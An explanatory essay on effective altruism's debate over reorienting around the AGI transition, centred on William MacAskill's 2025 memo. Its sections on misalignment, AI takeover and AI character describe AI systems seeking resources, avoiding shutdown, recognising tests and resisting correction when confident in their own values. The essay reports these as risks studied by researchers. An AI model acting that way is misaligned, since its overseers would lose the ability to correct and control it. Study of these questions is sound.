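# Should effective altruism reorient around the whole AGI transition?

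## Effective altruism, AGI and how the two met

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then try to do it with their money or careers. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned to get hens out of cages, drafted plans against the next pandemic and worked on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Effective altruists call the broad problems they work on cause areas, and they have always argued over which ones deserve the most money and work. Since 2024, much of that argument has been about AI and whether the movement should organize itself around the arrival of AI that matches human experts.

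### Where the movement came from

The philosophical starting point is an essay that Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, wrote in November 1971 while refugees were dying in East Bengal. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so anyone who accepts it owes the same help to a stranger ten thousand miles away. Singer considers the objection that nobody owes more than £5, because the relief fund would have enough if everyone gave that much. He answers that not everyone will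 give £5, so a larger gift will prevent more suffering.

An argument like this shows that people should help, but not which charity helps most. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, had looked into that question with some colleagues and found that good data often did not exist. In 2007 they set up GiveWell to do the research full time. They found large differences between charities. By GiveWell's estimate, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while the governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life at home.

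The other founding organizations came out of Oxford. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, an article on the movement's main discussion site, describes a calculation the philosopher Toby Ord made about his own future. One charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so an academic who kept living like a student could pay to cure about 42,000 people over a career. In 2009 Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the rough length of a working life. The two groups needed a shared legal body to pay staff, and seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.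 They did not intend the name for the public, but the whole movement came to be called effective altruism.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna brought large sums of money to effective altruism. Their foundation, Good Ventures, partnered with GiveWell in 2011. The partnership later became Open Philanthropy, a separate grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

### How effective altruists compare problems

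A donor choosing between malaria and AI cannot run a trial to settle the matter. Effective altruists use a rougher test with three parts: scale (how much better the world would be if people solved the problem), neglectedness (how few people and dollars already go to it) and tractability, also called solvability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve). Open Philanthropy devised the test, and 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, gives it exact definitions, which multiply together:

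good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. The three brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours suggests as a rule of thumb that when two problems are similar in scale, progress is roughly ten times harder on the one that already gets ten times the resources.

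*Effective altruism in depth* gives figures for comparing work on pandemics and terrorism. Terrorists have killed around 500,000 people in the last 50 years. COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million, about 42 times as many. The US spends around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism, about 35 times the roughly $8 billion it spends on preventing pandemics. If doubling the budget would solve the same fraction of either problem, an extra dollar does 42 × 35, or roughly 1,500, times as much good against pandemics.

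The 1,500 figure is not credible, because it compares worldwide deaths with American spending, counts no harm except deaths, and assumes the problems are equally tractable. Counterterrorism may also be the reason terrorists have killed so few people. But even if the figure is 100 times too high, pandemics still come out about 15 times ahead. Effective altruists accept such crude numbers because the gaps between problems are often bigger than the errors.

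The test is weaker where people disagree about what counts as good. To compare unlike problems, 80,000 Hours drew up a table of equivalents in which cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01% was worth as much as saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. It called such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Much of the case for AI as a cause depends on this one, and someone who gives less weight to people not yet born will set it differently and may get a different ranking.

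### What people fear from advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as an expert human, though some definitions are stricter than others. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) adds that "full" AGI must also cost less than the expert and learn from as few examples. He counts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as a first and very weak AGI. Two people can therefore agree on everything current systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) avoided this problem by defining "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

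An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI. Training a good human researcher takes years. Once AI could do the job, a company could run as many copies as its computers could support, and those copies would help to build better successors, which would do the research faster still. It is unclear whether this loop would keep accelerating, because experiments need chips and time, and ideas may get harder to find. 80,000 Hours cites economists who found that ideas have become harder to find in several fields, including semiconductors, where keeping up the pace has taken more and more researchers. MacAskill himself allows that the explosion could be slow or muted.

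Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn a goal that fits the rewarded examples but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be dangerous in one that plans better than people do. Such a system may try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both make almost any goal easier to reach.

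AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned systems take control of the future from humans. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* explains that superior intelligence and a goal incompatible with human well-being are enough for this, even if the machine hates no one and isn't conscious. *Effective altruism in depth* compares the position people would then be in to that of chimpanzees, whose future depends on humans. People disagree sharply about how likely this is, and much of the disagreement about the movement's direction comes from that dispute. AI safety, in the narrow sense used in this debate, is the technical and governance work aimed mainly at misalignment and catastrophic misuse.

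### How AI became a cause

The usual story, that effective altruists began with malaria nets and later turned to the dangers of AI, is about right for the movement's money but misleading about its people. The Economist's leader *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026) tells a version of this story, in which a geeky project to make giving more cost-effective turns into something far stranger.

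Karnofsky (2016) recalls that in 2007, the year he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, members of what would become the EA community introduced them to the risks of advanced AI and to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was the best-known writer in the rationality community, an online group devoted to clear reasoning, and was associated with what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two communities overlapped from early on. In the first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of three options: the far future, AI risk and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Concern about the far future was therefore already common among respondents by then. The survey cannot show which cause most of them put first, because they could choose several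 and only 813 people identified themselves as members.

Philosophers supplied much of the reasoning that led effective altruists to AI. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that an enormous number of future lives depends on what happens to technology now, and Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis made a fuller case for putting the far future first. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, grew out of work like this. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then turned many effective altruists towards AI in particular.

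EA funding then began to shift toward AI. Before 2014 GiveWell funded only global health and development. In 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority and place a larger bet on it that year than on any other focus area, though not necessarily in dollars. He gave the familiar reasons that it was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours that year rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, given its baseline assumptions. Readers could change those assumptions in a quiz, and the rating should not persuade anyone who rejects the weight that 80,000 Hours gave to future generations. By 2022 longtermism and existential risk still received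 only 34.3% of EA funding.

Early effective altruists often recommended "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From around 2015 the main organizations played this down, because billionaires had made money plentiful while people with the right skills were still scarce. Some effective altruists went to work on AI directly and helped start teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that try to prevent misalignment. According to The Economist, this partly backfired, because effective altruists who helped found new laboratories also created competition, which probably sped up AI.

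### FTX, and a field that no longer needed the name

One of the billionaires was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. His FTX Foundation had been a significant funder of EA projects, so the movement lost money in the collapse, along with its reputation and much of its morale. A few months after the bankruptcy, Time published allegations of sexual harassment and abuse within the community.

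MacAskill thinks the movement's leaders then made things worse by adopting what he calls a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for the brand instead of what was true and important. He does not claim to know what the right decisions were in the months after the collapse, but he blames this mentality for a decline in online discussion. He is not a detached witness. Agence France-Presse, in an explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026, notes that he reportedly brokered contacts between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk.

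It is hard to say how much of what followed was due to FTX, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and public interest in AI surged. Some people had also wanted to distance AI work from the EA label before then. In June 2022, five months before the bankruptcy, Claire Zabel argued that recruiters who cared most about existential risk should talk more about that risk and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. FTX probably sped up a separation that had already begun.

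AI safety now has its own institutions and no longer depends on effective altruism (EA) to exist. Newcomers can enter the field through MATS, a research fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors, or through several similar programmes, without ever meeting an effective altruist. On university campuses, AI safety groups have often displaced EA groups. Some people in the field also have reason to avoid the EA label, which officials in the Trump administration were attacking by 2026. The field is still much smaller than the AI industry. The EA movement's website estimates that there are a few thousand alignment researchers, compared with hundreds of thousands or possibly millions of people making AI more powerful.

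That left effective altruists unsure what their movement was for. MacAskill's 2025 memo sketched three possible futures for it, and the wider debate contains five positions:

- Effective altruists should take on the whole AGI transition, the period in which society adapts to AGI and the changes it brings, and work on neglected problems such as AI-enabled coups and the welfare of AI systems as well as on misalignment.
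- They should concentrate on misalignment, because a world that loses control to AI systems will have little chance to fix anything else.
- AI safety should go on without EA, which spotted the problem early and can now fade away without much loss.
- The movement should hold to its principles and promote those above any set of causes, AI included.
- It should return to its classic causes of global health and development, animal welfare and effective giving.

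## The proposal to take on the whole AGI transition

The fullest case for taking on the whole AGI transition is MacAskill's memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which he published in October 2025. He first wrote it for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run the movement's organizations and could act on his advice. By then he had left Oxford for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle the move to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people. He was therefore asking the movement to take up roughly the questions his own organization works on. He presumably works on them because he thinks they matter, but he may overrate their importance.

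### The two attitudes MacAskill rejects

Some effective altruists have come to see EA as a legacy movement that can fade now that AI safety sustains itself. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill attributed this attitude both to AI systems from GPT-4 onwards, which reasoned well enough to make AGI look closer than most people had expected, and to several serious setbacks that EA suffered at about the same time.

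Mjreard described the same mood in 2025 in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. According to the essay, people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, a shift that felt to insiders like a "tidal wave". Mjreard summarized their attitude as thanking EA for finding the right problem and adding "we'll take it from here". This is an insider's impression, though MacAskill evidently shared it.

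Other effective altruists also think AI safety has outgrown the movement, but they conclude that EA should go back to its original causes.

MacAskill disputes an assumption behind both attitudes, that AI is one problem, which one field has taken over. He thinks AGI raises many problems, that AI safety in the narrow sense deals with only some of them, and that almost nobody is working on the others. If he is right, the growth of AI safety is not a reason to wind EA up or send it back to its classic causes. In his alternative, which he calls the third way, the movement would make a good AGI transition a major focus, though not its only one.

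### A longer list of causes

The movement's usual list of causes is short: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, preventing pandemics, and "meta" work, which means building the movement itself and comparing causes. MacAskill keeps all five and adds these:

- AI character, the values and dispositions that an AI system shows
- AI welfare, the interests AI systems may have if their lives can go well or badly
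- economic and political rights for AI systems
- epistemic disruption, or damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, for instance through AI persuasion
- AI tools that help people reason, make decisions and coordinate
- AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power with the help of advanced AI
- preserving democracy
- gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them
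- space governance, the rules for who may use what lies beyond Earth
- s-risks, possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale
- macrostrategy, research on the big picture that should guide the other choices

The eleven additions overlap a good deal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that in the near term most of the impact of AI character comes through its effect on other problems, such as concentration of power. An AI system that refuses to help someone seize power is a success for work on both AI character and preventing coups. Treating the additions as eleven separate opportunities therefore counts some of the benefits twice.

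MacAskill calls the whole field AGI preparedness. On his website he describes it as trying to work out where rapid AI-driven change will lead, what challenges it will bring and what people should do about them now.

He also gave rough figures for the shift. The new agenda would make up about 30% or more of the movement's curriculum and about 50% of its online debate. About 15% of the movement's people would work on it for now, and 30% or more later. It makes sense for the share of debate to be much larger than the share of people, because nobody yet knows what to do about these subjects. People can also join the debate without changing jobs, as when someone who distributes bednets reads and argues about AI welfare.

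Whether other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, would lose people depends heavily on how fast the movement grows. Suppose it has 10,000 members, of whom 1,500 (15%) work on the new agenda. If the movement stays the same size, another 1,500 people would have to leave other work for the agenda to reach 30%. In the interview, MacAskill put recent growth in the Centre for Effective Altruism's main metrics at about 20% a year. If membership grew at that rate for five years, the movement would have about 24,900 members, and 30% of them would be about 7,500. About 40% of the newcomers would have to choose the new agenda, but the number of people doing other work would still double, from 8,500 to about 17,400. The Centre's metrics are not a count of members, so this is only an illustration.

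### His reasons, and the limits he sets

MacAskill's main reason is that the added problems are extremely important and neglected. He thinks one more person working on them will generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety or related governance work. This could be true even if each of them matters less than misalignment. By the rule of thumb in the last section, progress is about ten times easier on a problem that gets a tenth of the resources, other things being equal. So if a problem is a fifth as important as misalignment but has a tenth of the people, one more person would do about twice as much good there. The weak point is the assumption that other things are equal, since a problem may have few people working on it because nobody knows how to make progress.

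His best example is AI character. He said in the interview that a handful of people, even at the leading companies, decide how AI systems behave when millions of users ask them for advice. Anthropic and OpenAI had teams for this, but Google DeepMind, when he last heard, did not. He called AI rights and wellbeing the most obvious field for people with an EA way of thinking, and predicted that both would be quite mainstream in five years. If that prediction is right, the field will not stay neglected for long, so the case for entering early is stronger than the case for staying.

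He also thinks the movement is "intellectually adrift", and that hard new questions would give it something to think about again. The figures he gave in the interview don't show whether he is right, because a movement can attract donors and still run short of new ideas. He estimated that the money moved to effective charities had grown by 40% or 50% in a year, from $1.2 or $1.3 billion to about $1.8 billion, though the final numbers were not in. Giving What We Can took 1,600 new pledges in 2022 and only 600 in 2023, but its growth had since recovered to 20% or 30% a year.

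The last reason concerns AI safety. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his main case was about everything besides alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), but that readers of a draft objected that EA habits of mind matter for alignment too. Much safety work deals with today's models, but a superintelligent system would be much harder to align because it might recognize every test, keep learning after training and reflect on its own values. Some researchers told him that colleagues who think about this bigger picture contribute much more than those who treat AI safety as a job.

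Of his three reasons, this one is the strongest argument against the idea of EA as a legacy movement. Someone who cares only about misalignment can ignore AI welfare and space governance, but has to care if safety research goes worse without effective altruists. This reason also has the weakest evidence, since it rests on what some unnamed researchers told him, and they may well be praising people who think as they do.

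MacAskill does not want EA to focus entirely on AGI, so global health and factory farming stay on the list. He would also reassess the plan in about five years, around 2030. This makes sense for a plan that relies on neglectedness, but he would need to say in advance what would make him change course, since by then many people will have built careers on the plan.

### Cultivating the movement before growing it

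MacAskill distinguishes between growing EA and cultivating it. Growing means bringing in more people and money. Cultivating means improving the culture and knowledge of the people already there. He favours cultivation and explains why with a production function, the formula economists use to relate what goes into an economy to what comes out:

V = A · f(K, L)

In the equation V = A · f(K, L), V is the value the movement produces, K is its capital (money), L is its labour (people's work) and A is its culture and knowledge. Because A multiplies f(K, L), an improvement in A adds more value when the movement has more money and people.

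Putting numbers on this requires a form for f. A common choice is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

f(K, L) = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on money relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is 1 they are perfect substitutes, and lower values make substitution harder. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Suppose α is ½ and ρ is −1, so that a movement with plenty of money but few people soon gains little from more money. The formula then simplifies to 2KL ÷ (K + L). The table shows the effect of raising A from 1 to 1.1.

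| | K | L | f(K, L) | V when A = 1 | V when A = 1.1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Four times the money | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 176 | 16 |
| Four times the money and labour | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 440 | 40 |

The same improvement in culture and knowledge is worth four times as much to a movement four times as big. Extra money alone helps much less, because there are too few people to use it. The effect is also smaller with the growth MacAskill reported. If money rises by 44% and labour by 20%, f rises from 100 to about 131, and the improvement in A is worth about 13 instead of 10.

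MacAskill's footnote on the CES function mistakenly multiplies the capital and labour terms inside the bracket, where the standard form adds them. Multiplying K^ρ by L^ρ and raising the result to 1/ρ gives K times L, whatever ρ is. The function then no longer describes how easily money replaces people, and doubling both inputs quadruples the output instead of doubling it. The mistake does not harm his argument, because A multiplies f in either version.

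A more serious problem is that the formula does not show that cultivating beats growing. In every row of the table, a 10% improvement in A raises V by 10%. With the standard CES function, so does a 10% increase in both money and labour. Which is better therefore depends on which takes fewer resources. In a movement of 100 people, 10% more labour means finding 10 recruits, and in a movement of 400 it means finding 40. A new idea takes the same effort to discover in either case and everybody can use it, so knowledge becomes the better choice as the movement grows. Culture is different because somebody has to pass it on to each newcomer, so the effort required rises with the number of newcomers.

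The formula also treats A, K and L as separate, but in practice they affect one another. If money and labour both grow by 20% but the influx lowers A by more than about 17%, the movement produces less than before. Changes in A also affect K and L. Fewer people took the Giving What We Can pledge after FTX collapsed, probably because trust in the movement had fallen. Both effects are reasons to look after the culture, perhaps stronger ones than the multiplication itself.

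### Where the idea came from

The phrase "third wave" predates the memo and at first meant something else. *The 3rd wave of EA is coming*, a post written before FTX's bankruptcy, suggested that 2021 and 2022 might mark the start of a new phase with much more money and public attention. In November 2022 the author added a note that the funding situation now looked markedly weaker.

Ben West, who then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the phrase a meaning closer to MacAskill's in 2023. He divided the movement's history into a first wave, short of money and centred on global health, and a second, short of talent and centred on longtermism. A third wave seemed to be starting in 2023, because money had become scarcer and AI safety was becoming relatively mainstream. West sketched three scenarios for it:

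- Politics and civil society: the public wants heavy regulation of AI, and the typical EA project is a grassroots petition for a moratorium.
- Forefront of weirdness: AI safety leaves EA, and effective altruists turn to subjects that still sound strange, such as digital sentience.
- Return to non-AI causes: AI safety leaves and takes its advocates with it, and EA goes back to raising donations, with animal welfare as its leading cause.

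With his third way, MacAskill is betting that one movement can take on the strange new subjects from the forefront of weirdness while keeping both AI safety and the classic causes. That may be difficult. A reader of West's post thought the forefront of weirdness and the return to earlier causes conflicted enough that two separate groups might each do better.

West was not claiming to predict anything, and he was unsure whether a third wave existed. Another effective altruist soon counted topics on the EA Forum and found no clear waves, only a mostly recent rise in posts about AI safety. West and MacAskill also did not arrive at the idea independently, since West credited MacAskill with the thought that EA had gone through waves and with the analogy that EA is to AI safety as the Quakers were to the abolition of slavery.

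Chris Leong and Arden Koehler also proposed reorientations of this kind before MacAskill published his memo. Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, also wrote a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum. She preferred to speak of making AI go well because people take "AI safety" to mean technical work on misalignment, and she also had in mind power grabs, digital minds, engineered pandemics and gradual disempowerment. Koehler argues that organizations working on AI should keep teaching EA because the work needs its way of thinking, whereas MacAskill argues that EA should take on more of the work. Someone could accept Koehler's argument and still want the movement to spend its own time on malaria.

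### What MacAskill has said since

In the February 2026 interview, MacAskill kept the proposal and clarified what he was defending. His interviewer suggested that the EA name now reminds people of Bankman-Fried, and of projects such as the Shrimp Welfare Project that might put off people who only want AGI to go well. MacAskill replied that he was not promoting the brand and had no attachment to the words. He said that he believes women should have the vote but does not call himself a suffragette, and that the best outcome would be for the idea of EA to feel just as quaint. He cares about a mindset of trying to see what is true, caring in proportion to how much is at stake, and taking strange ideas seriously without believing them just because they are strange.

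If the mindset is what matters and the name can go, then someone who leaves EA for AI safety but keeps thinking the same way has lost nothing that MacAskill values. This brings him closer to the people he disagrees with than the memo might suggest. They still disagree about whether the mindset would survive without a movement to teach it. In the interview, he described the mindset at some length but said less about who would pass it on.

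Wiblin (2026), who conducted the interview, summarized the fields MacAskill recommends as AI rights and welfare, AI character, preventing coups and concentrations of power, and the hard part of alignment. This list is much shorter than the memo's and includes some safety work, but it leaves out space governance and epistemic disruption.

MacAskill calls his goal viatopia, a state of society from which people are on track to reach a future at least 90% as good as the best one possible. He compares aiming for it to a lost traveller climbing to higher ground before picking a route. He thinks utopians, who choose the destination now, risk building in their own moral mistakes, while people who simply fix one visible problem after another have no way to tell that some problems, such as a permanent dictatorship, matter far more than the rest. His list is so long partly because a society that avoids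 AI takeover could still end up unable to reach a very good future. The show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, a November 2025 interview, present his view as a claim that improving the quality of the future deserves equal priority with preventing catastrophe.

The wider agenda also affects what he would ask governments to do. Listeners most wanted to know why he does not push for a pause in AI development. He favours slowing down once AI systems start doing AI research, because he thinks that is the dangerous period. He opposes stopping new training runs now, because companies that lag behind would catch up while everybody stockpiled chips, and progress would then be faster if anyone broke the agreement. He would rather the US government required each frontier company to have a constitution setting out what its AI is meant to do, and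 to give the government very strong evidence that the model follows it. He thinks modest measures like this are much more likely to happen than an international pause. People who expect an AI takeover will answer that a measure's likelihood doesn't matter if it is too weak to prevent one.

MacAskill's more recent public work still covers EA's other causes as well as AI. For the tenth anniversary of his book *Doing Good Better*, he prepared a new edition with updated figures and a new preface but otherwise much the same content. In March 2026 he spoke with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris on the Making Sense episode *EA, AI, and the End of Work*, whose listed topics include global health and pandemics as well as the intelligence explosion and concentrated AI power. This fits his promise that EA would not go all in on AI.

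### Choosing causes before comparing them

Effective altruists usually compare problems before they recommend one. An objection to the memo is that MacAskill recommends that people enter a long list of new causes without first comparing them with one another. He argues that the causes are important and neglected as a group, but he does not rank AI character against space governance, or say how the 15% of people should divide themselves among them.

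Spreading people across many causes could greatly reduce the good they do. Suppose there are ten new causes, and a person does ten units of good working on the best one but only one unit working on any other. If people spread themselves evenly, they average 1.9 units each, less than a fifth of what they would achieve if they all worked on the best cause. The real loss would be smaller, because returns would diminish as people crowded into one cause. But effective altruists themselves hold that large gaps between problems are common.

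MacAskill's partial answer, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is that people with an EA mindset have been good at going into "weird, poorly scoped areas" and then working out what matters most in them. On that account, people enter a brand-new field before comparing causes, because nobody outside it knows enough to judge it. Early work on AI risk went roughly this way. His plan for half of online debate to cover the new agenda also makes more sense if comparing these causes is part of the work.

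The answer justifies sending a few people into each field to find out. It does less to justify a target of 30% or more of the movement, since the comparisons ought to be done by the time that many people had moved. It also doesn't help a student who has to choose a career this year, because a list without a ranking is of limited use to them. MacAskill could meet much of the objection by making the target for people depend on what the first entrants find.

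## The problems beyond misalignment that the proposal adds

Sending people into new fields makes sense only if those fields contain problems that cannot wait. Seven months before the memo appeared, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that they do. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments and companies would then have far less time than usual to make a series of decisions that are hard to reverse.

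### A century of progress in a decade

The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year. Together, the two AI trends would multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 every year. If human and AI research effort each started at one unit and these trends held, a year later human effort would be 1.04 and AI effort 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26.

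Thirteen times the research effort would not bring thirteen times the progress. Experiments take time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. In their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, they still expect a century of progress in a decade, even if companies soon stop adding computing power and software improves more slowly than it has. This depends on AI that can stand in for human researchers. If it could do only nine-tenths of a researcher's job, the people doing the rest at the old speed would soon slow overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half, and think it could easily start in the next ten years.

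Faster progress would matter much less if everything sped up together. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. But people would still think and argue at the old speed, so the scenario is closer to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

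Some mistakes people make in such a decade could last. A regime could copy the values of its AI officials unchanged for centuries, whereas human supporters can lose faith in it. Two countries could also set AI systems to enforce a treaty for ever, even if both came to regret it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a long list of possible projects, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. His example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made it easier for countries other than the US to join. He warns that many ideas on the list may be misguided or even harmful.

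Some of these problems can't be left to superintelligence, because they will arrive before an AI that can solve them or because some solutions are available only beforehand. For example, the US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting all of them. They could make that deal now, while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have no reason to agree to it afterwards. Many people who expect superintelligence would still leave all these problems to it, since they think a misaligned AI will take over and an aligned one will solve everything else better than people could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching for drugs by hand just before AI does it far faster, and they would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later. Finnveden (2024),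 in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, had already collected projects outside alignment, most of them valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed.

### AI character

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution of about 20,000 words describing the values and ethical framework it wants Claude to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, discuss how Anthropic uses the document. Askell, Anthropic's head of personality alignment, and her colleagues use it in supervised learning, where a model learns from example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where training rewards the answers that best fit the constitution.

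A model's character matters more than any one adviser's. A human adviser asked to defend a bad policy may flatter the politician or push back, but either response affects only one office. A model's tendency to flatter or push back affects every office that uses it, and the effect grows as people rely on these systems for more important decisions.

Alignment would not settle how a model ought to behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President orders something that may be unconstitutional, it is unclear how confident the system must be before it refuses. Engineers could align the system perfectly with a high threshold or a low one, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

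The choice can also conflict with safety. MacAskill distinguishes value-alignment, meaning that an AI system aims to do good, from corrigibility, meaning that it lets people correct it. He thinks good values would help even after a takeover, because a system that cared about people a little might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and take only the resources beyond the solar system. But a system that trusts its own values has a reason to resist correction, and MacAskill accepts that this trade-off may be serious. He would prefer an AI that is uncertain about ethics and keeps trying to find out what is good, but he doubts that companies will build one, because they will want a product whose moral judgments customers can predict.

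Commercial pressure may leave companies little choice about their models' character, since an unpopular one will lose them business. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, reply that the constraints are loose, that some changes do a lot of good at little commercial cost, and that early choices may persist. The reply is most convincing for rare emergencies. Few customers will choose a coding assistant by how it would respond to an illegal military order, so the company is fairly free to decide.

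The field's biggest gap is outside scrutiny. According to *What Kind of Person Is Your AI?*, a JD Supra article for lawyers, the three leading AI companies have each published an approach to model behaviour. The first project listed in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is an independent organization that would compare these documents with how the models behave in long conversations and other realistic tests. The organization would look at honesty in reasoning, concern for others and whether a model refuses the right requests. The research behind such tests is still at an early stage. Forethought published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* in April 2026, and its author described it as the result of a couple of days' work, with very tentative conclusions.

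### AI welfare and rights

Nobody knows what makes a physical system conscious, so companies may build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressures to make the question harder. Customers will pay for AI companions and imitations of dead relatives, so companies will build systems that act as if they had feelings, whether or not they do. Owners will also find it convenient to train systems to deny that they are conscious or to say that they enjoy serving. A system's statements about itself would then be poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

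An aligned AI system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still have a miserable existence. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to chickens, which have no say in being bred for fast growth. Some proposed remedies create new problems. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would control elections. Rights to own property and refuse work might make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more power, or less likely by giving them a lawful way to get what they want.

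Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. If "several" means three, the number could be anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions. An estimate that wide can justify looking into the problem, but it helps little in deciding how many people should work on it.

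Birnbaum (2026) takes up that decision in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*. He went to a conference on AI consciousness and welfare expecting the subject to be a top cause, and left still thinking the stakes could be enormous but less sure that anyone can do much about them yet. He estimates that fewer than 50 people work on it full time, compared with a few thousand on AI safety. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, the usual reasoning about neglectedness would imply that an additional person does dozens of times as much good working on digital minds. Birnbaum thinks digital minds are much less tractable, because researchers have no reliable signs of consciousness and cannot tell whether a given change would make a system better off. A reader of his post added that a language model's words may not be evidence of the feelings of whatever is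 doing the computing.

Birnbaum also separates helping the AI systems of the next few years from influencing how people treat digital minds in the far future. The near-term systems may be a small fraction of the digital minds that ever exist. How the far-future ones are treated may depend on institutions and AI researchers that do not exist yet, and aligned AGI might answer the hard questions faster than people can. But he points out that people would still have to trust its answers, which may require them to make some progress themselves. He cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist largely because it took hold before people had thought seriously about it. If so, AI companies could establish a similar practice before anyone objects. The same history also gives reason for pessimism, since most people who learn about factory farming keep buying its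 products, and Birnbaum notes that moral concern often collapses once it requires sacrifice.

Forethought suggests a project that doesn't require settling whether AI systems are conscious. An independent organization would broker deals with AI systems that might be misaligned but are too weak to take over. It would promise never to lie to them, hold money for them, and reward those that revealed their real goals or helped with alignment research. A reputation for keeping promises takes time to build, which is a reason to start with small deals now.

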